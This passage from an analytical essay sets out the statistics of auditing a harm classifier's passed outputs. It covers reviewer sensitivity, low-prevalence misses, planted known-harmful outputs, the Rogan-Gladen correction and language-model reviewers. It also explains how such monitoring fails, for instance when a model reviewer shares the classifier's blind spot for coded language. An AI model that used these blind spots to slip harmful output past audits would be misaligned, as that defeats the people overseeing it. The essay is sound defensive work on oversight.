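Sensitivity may be much lower for the rarest kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At a sensitivity of 27%, a clean audit gives a bound of 11/n. Reviewers could be most likely to overlook weapons instructions, which already need the largest samples.

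Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, and feedback after every decision strengthened this reluctance. Rarity didn't reliably change how well people could tell targets from other items. Effects tended to be larger in small studies, which suggests the average is inflated. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1%. Inattention may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

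Most attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered known targets with feedback through the search, which reduced misses without increasing false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target and only one appeared among the known targets, people got no better at finding the other.

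A majority vote can miss more harmful outputs than a single reviewer does. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and the majority of seven missed more. If most people would overlook a target, a majority of any group of reviewers will usually overlook it too. An audit should therefore count an output as a provisional finding if any reviewer calls it harmful.

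Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the cells they got feedback on were cancerous, instead of 20%. Asking participants for probabilities and then adjusting the group's average against known answers reduced the group's miss rate to about 9%, but this method wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy cells.

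### From images to text

Auditors read text, so these miss rates don't apply to them directly, but some evidence from text is similar. In a simulation of office email, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, which had people act as an ethics board and judge 240 written research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared this result with the search experiments, and feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In the experiments Caruso and colleagues review, people who sorted items without feedback broadened their definition of a target as targets became rare, while people who got feedback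 narrowed it.

Auditors rarely get feedback on outputs they pass, so they may well become stricter about borderline answers. Finding one dangerous paragraph in a long conversation is more like visual search, and a reader whose mind wanders can miss it however strict they are. The search experiments therefore seem to be a reasonable warning about missed harm in long outputs, but a poor guide to short ones. They don't give operators a value of s to use in the formula for either.

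Agreement between reviewers can't establish s either. Redwood's two contractors agreed on 99.6% of the sentences in its injury test, but mostly because nearly all the sentences were harmless. Their 391 disagreements equal 16% of the 2,447 injuries. The contractors were judging a fairly concrete harm, and experts judging a vaguer one might disagree more. Grossman and Cormack estimate 65% recall for one legal expert checked by another. Using that figure as s would raise the bound to 4.6/n.

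Some of that disagreement is about what the policy means rather than what the text contains, so the operator has to decide in advance whose judgment counts as correct. Comparing two systems is less demanding. In *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) compared document-review methods fairly without infallible labels by having independent assessors judge a random sample.

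### Hiding known harmful outputs in the audit

The most direct way to measure s is to mix known harmful outputs into the audit without telling reviewers which they are. The share that reviewers recognise estimates s under the conditions of the audit, including boredom and time pressure. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use their method this way. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection. Becker and colleagues describe how it adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one.

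Suppose an operator hides 50 harmful outputs among 27,000 passed ones, and reviewers recognise 45 of the hidden outputs but find no others. The best estimate of s is 90%, which would give a bound of 11% on the miss rate if it were exact. Because it comes from only 50 outputs, the operator has to split the 5% risk of error between s and elusion. At 97.5% confidence s is at least 78%, and the bound on the miss rate becomes

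- elusion: at most 3.69/(27,000 × 0.78), or about 1 in 5,700
- miss rate: at most 15%

If reviewers had recognised all 50 hidden outputs, the bound would be 13%. If they had recognised 450 of 500, the bound would fall only from 15% to 14%, so a few dozen hidden outputs are enough for most purposes.

The choice of hidden outputs matters more than their number. Outputs the classifier caught are easy to obtain, but their harm is probably more obvious than the harm it missed. Tests of the classifier on known examples have the same bias. Past misses found through user complaints or expert searches are better, though they are still not a random sample of misses.

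Hidden outputs also affect s, which they are used to measure. A classifier at the 10% limit leaves about 3 harmful outputs in a sample of 27,000, so adding 50 makes harm almost 18 times as common. If reviewers are told when they catch harm, they may also get better at spotting harm like the hidden examples but not other kinds, as in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. The measured s would then be too high for the harm the audit is meant to find. Operators can limit this by varying the hidden outputs and withholding feedback until the audit ends.

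### When reviewers report harm that isn't there

Now suppose reviewers recognise all harm but wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs harmful. People who did this would be performing well. If every disagreement between Redwood's two contractors was a false alarm by one of them, each contractor wrongly reported an injury in about 1 in 500 harmless sentences.

If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, 27,000 reviews produce about 27 false findings. A classifier at the 10% miss-rate limit adds about 3 true ones. Counting all 30 as real misses puts the miss rate at up to 60%. With a perfect classifier, the 27 false findings alone would give a bound of 58%, so the audit results would hardly differ between the two classifiers. For a perfect classifier to have a 90% chance of an audit with no findings, reviewers could make no more than about one false report in 256,000 outputs.

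The remedy is to have another expert judge the findings without knowing the earlier decisions. To hide those decisions, the operator has to mix the 30 findings with outputs that the earlier reviewer called harmless. Adding 270 of these makes 300 extra reviews, about 1% of the audit. If the expert confirms exactly the 3 real misses, the bound falls from 60% to 22%.

The expert may not be that accurate, because outputs that misled one reader are likely to mislead another. If the expert wrongly confirmed a fifth of the false findings, about 8 would remain and the bound would be 35%. That bound would still be valid but looser than necessary, since false findings can only raise it.

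Wrongly dismissing a real finding is worse, because it lowers the bound. A harmful output now counts only if both readers recognise it, so the s in the formula becomes the product of their sensitivities. If each recognises 90% of harmful outputs, s is 81%, and using that value raises the bound with 3 confirmed findings from 22% to 26%. The second review also can't recover harm that the first reader overlooked, because the 270 outputs added for disguise are so few that they would contain some of it only by luck. To measure the sensitivity of the whole process, the operator should pass the hidden harmful outputs through both stages.

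### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An operator could instead leave the false findings in and subtract the expected number. Let p be the share of sampled outputs that reviewers call harmful, and a the share of harmless outputs that they wrongly call harmful. True and false findings together make up

p = se + a(1 − e)

Solving for elusion gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which appeared earlier as a correction for the classifier's flags:

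e = (p − a) / (s − a)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. With 30 findings in 27,000 reviews, *a* at 1 in 1,000 and *s* at 100%, the formula gives the correct elusion, about 1 in 9,000.

But the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers. The 30 findings have a 95% interval of about 20 to 43 from chance. Subtracting the 27 expected false reports leaves between −7 and 16 real misses, so the miss rate could be from zero to 37%. The correction also requires a very accurate value of a, the rate of false reports. If a were 10% lower than assumed, the estimate would be 5.7 real misses, and if it were 10% higher, the estimate would be 0.3. Measuring a to within 10% would take about 384,000 outputs known to be harmless, 14 times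 as many as the audit itself.

Published corrections have produced negative rates even when the measured rates were much higher than those considered here. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs drawn from different peer reviews were similar. The model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, or 3.2%, so whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected rate was negative and the study set it to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the error rate for one film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

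The first of these studies includes the uncertainty in s and a in its intervals by repeatedly redrawing both from their observed values. Like Redwood's bootstrap, this method can't account for errors absent from the data. If the model had been right about all 94 dissimilar pairs, its true error rate could still have been about 3%, some 280 times the permitted elusion in the running example.

The denominator can also make the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this happens when s is not much larger than a, because the reviewer then barely distinguishes harmful from harmless outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval and a way to divide labelling effort between estimating s and estimating a. When harm is rare, nearly all of that effort has to go to a. Having an expert check 30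 findings takes much less work than measuring a precisely enough, so it is the better choice for a harm audit.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could make much larger samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest replaced human labellers with a model in its daily measurements, the cost fell more than tenfold and results arrived about 15 times faster. The system labels more than a million items a day.

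Pinterest requires its labelling model to reach a minimum standard on examples labelled by policy experts before a measurement goes live. Afterwards, people label a random subsample of each day's items, and the company periodically retests the model on new expert-labelled examples. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5%. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the model's sensitivity, or recall, which can't be worked out from F1 alone. A labeller with 85% recall and 85% precision has almost the same F1 score as one with 75% recall and 98% precision, but the second would make the bound after a clean audit 13% higher.

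A less sensitive reviewer can give a tighter bound if it is cheap enough to review many more outputs. If a model review costs a tenth as much as a human review, the budget for 27,000 human reviews pays for 270,000 model reviews. If the model recognised only half of the harm, a sample with no confirmed findings would still bound the miss rate at about 2%, which is much tighter than perfect human reviewers could achieve with the smaller sample. If the model falsely reported 1 output in 1,000, experts would have about 270 findings to check.

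False reports can be far more common than that, and a test on common harms may not reveal it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested the open model Zephyr on tweets, 43.0% of which were hateful. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors cancelled, so it also labeled 43.0% of the tweets hateful. At the same error rates, it would report about 2 of the 3 real misses in the 27,000-output audit, along with about 6,450 false ones.

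The system around the model also affects s. Zhang and colleagues' automated check on a food-ordering chatbot had flagged none of 100 conversations, but they found that the judge model could detect the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of the notes triggered the check because it responded only to technical failures and fixed rules. The scoring form also had no category for errors in a customer's order or its confirmation, and the model filed 113 of 114 notes about such errors under "brand voice". Hidden harmful outputs should therefore go through the complete reviewing system, not just the model.

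### Blind spots shared with the classifier

The calculation for 270,000 model reviews assumes that the model detects half of the harm the classifier missed, though its sensitivity to all harm could be much higher. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harm and the model detects 95%. If their errors are independent, the model detects 95% of the classifier's misses. In the worst case, it detects everything the classifier caught and only half of what it missed. If both catch 90% and miss exactly the same harmful outputs, s is zero for an audit of passed outputs.

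The formula 3/(ns) doesn't bound the miss rate when the reviewer misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier. Suppose the classifier in the running example misses 10,000 harmful outputs, half of the total, because they use coded language it can't interpret. A model reviewer with the same weakness could read all 9,980,000 passed outputs and find nothing. Testing the reviewer on hidden examples that the classifier had caught would make the reviewer's sensitivity look close to 100%.

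Using a model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of another kind of automated judge.

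Combining many models helps only if the operator doesn't rely on a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%. An operator could send an output to experts whenever any model calls it harmful, but the experts would then also receive every model's false reports. None of these three studies tested models on recognising harm, so it is uncertain how often models overlook the same harmful outputs.

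Experts therefore still have to judge the models' findings, choose and label the hidden examples, and read a random sample of passed outputs without seeing the models' verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which biases human labels towards that verdict.

Only the expert sample limits how much harm of the kinds the models can't detect could remain. If experts read 3,000 passed outputs and find no harm, the miss rate is at most 50%, assuming the experts overlook nothing. If models then review 270,000 more outputs and find no harm, this can show that the kinds they detect are much rarer than this bound allows, but it doesn't lower the overall bound unless the operator assumes something about the other kinds. Without such an assumption, a 10% bound still takes 27,000 expert reviews.
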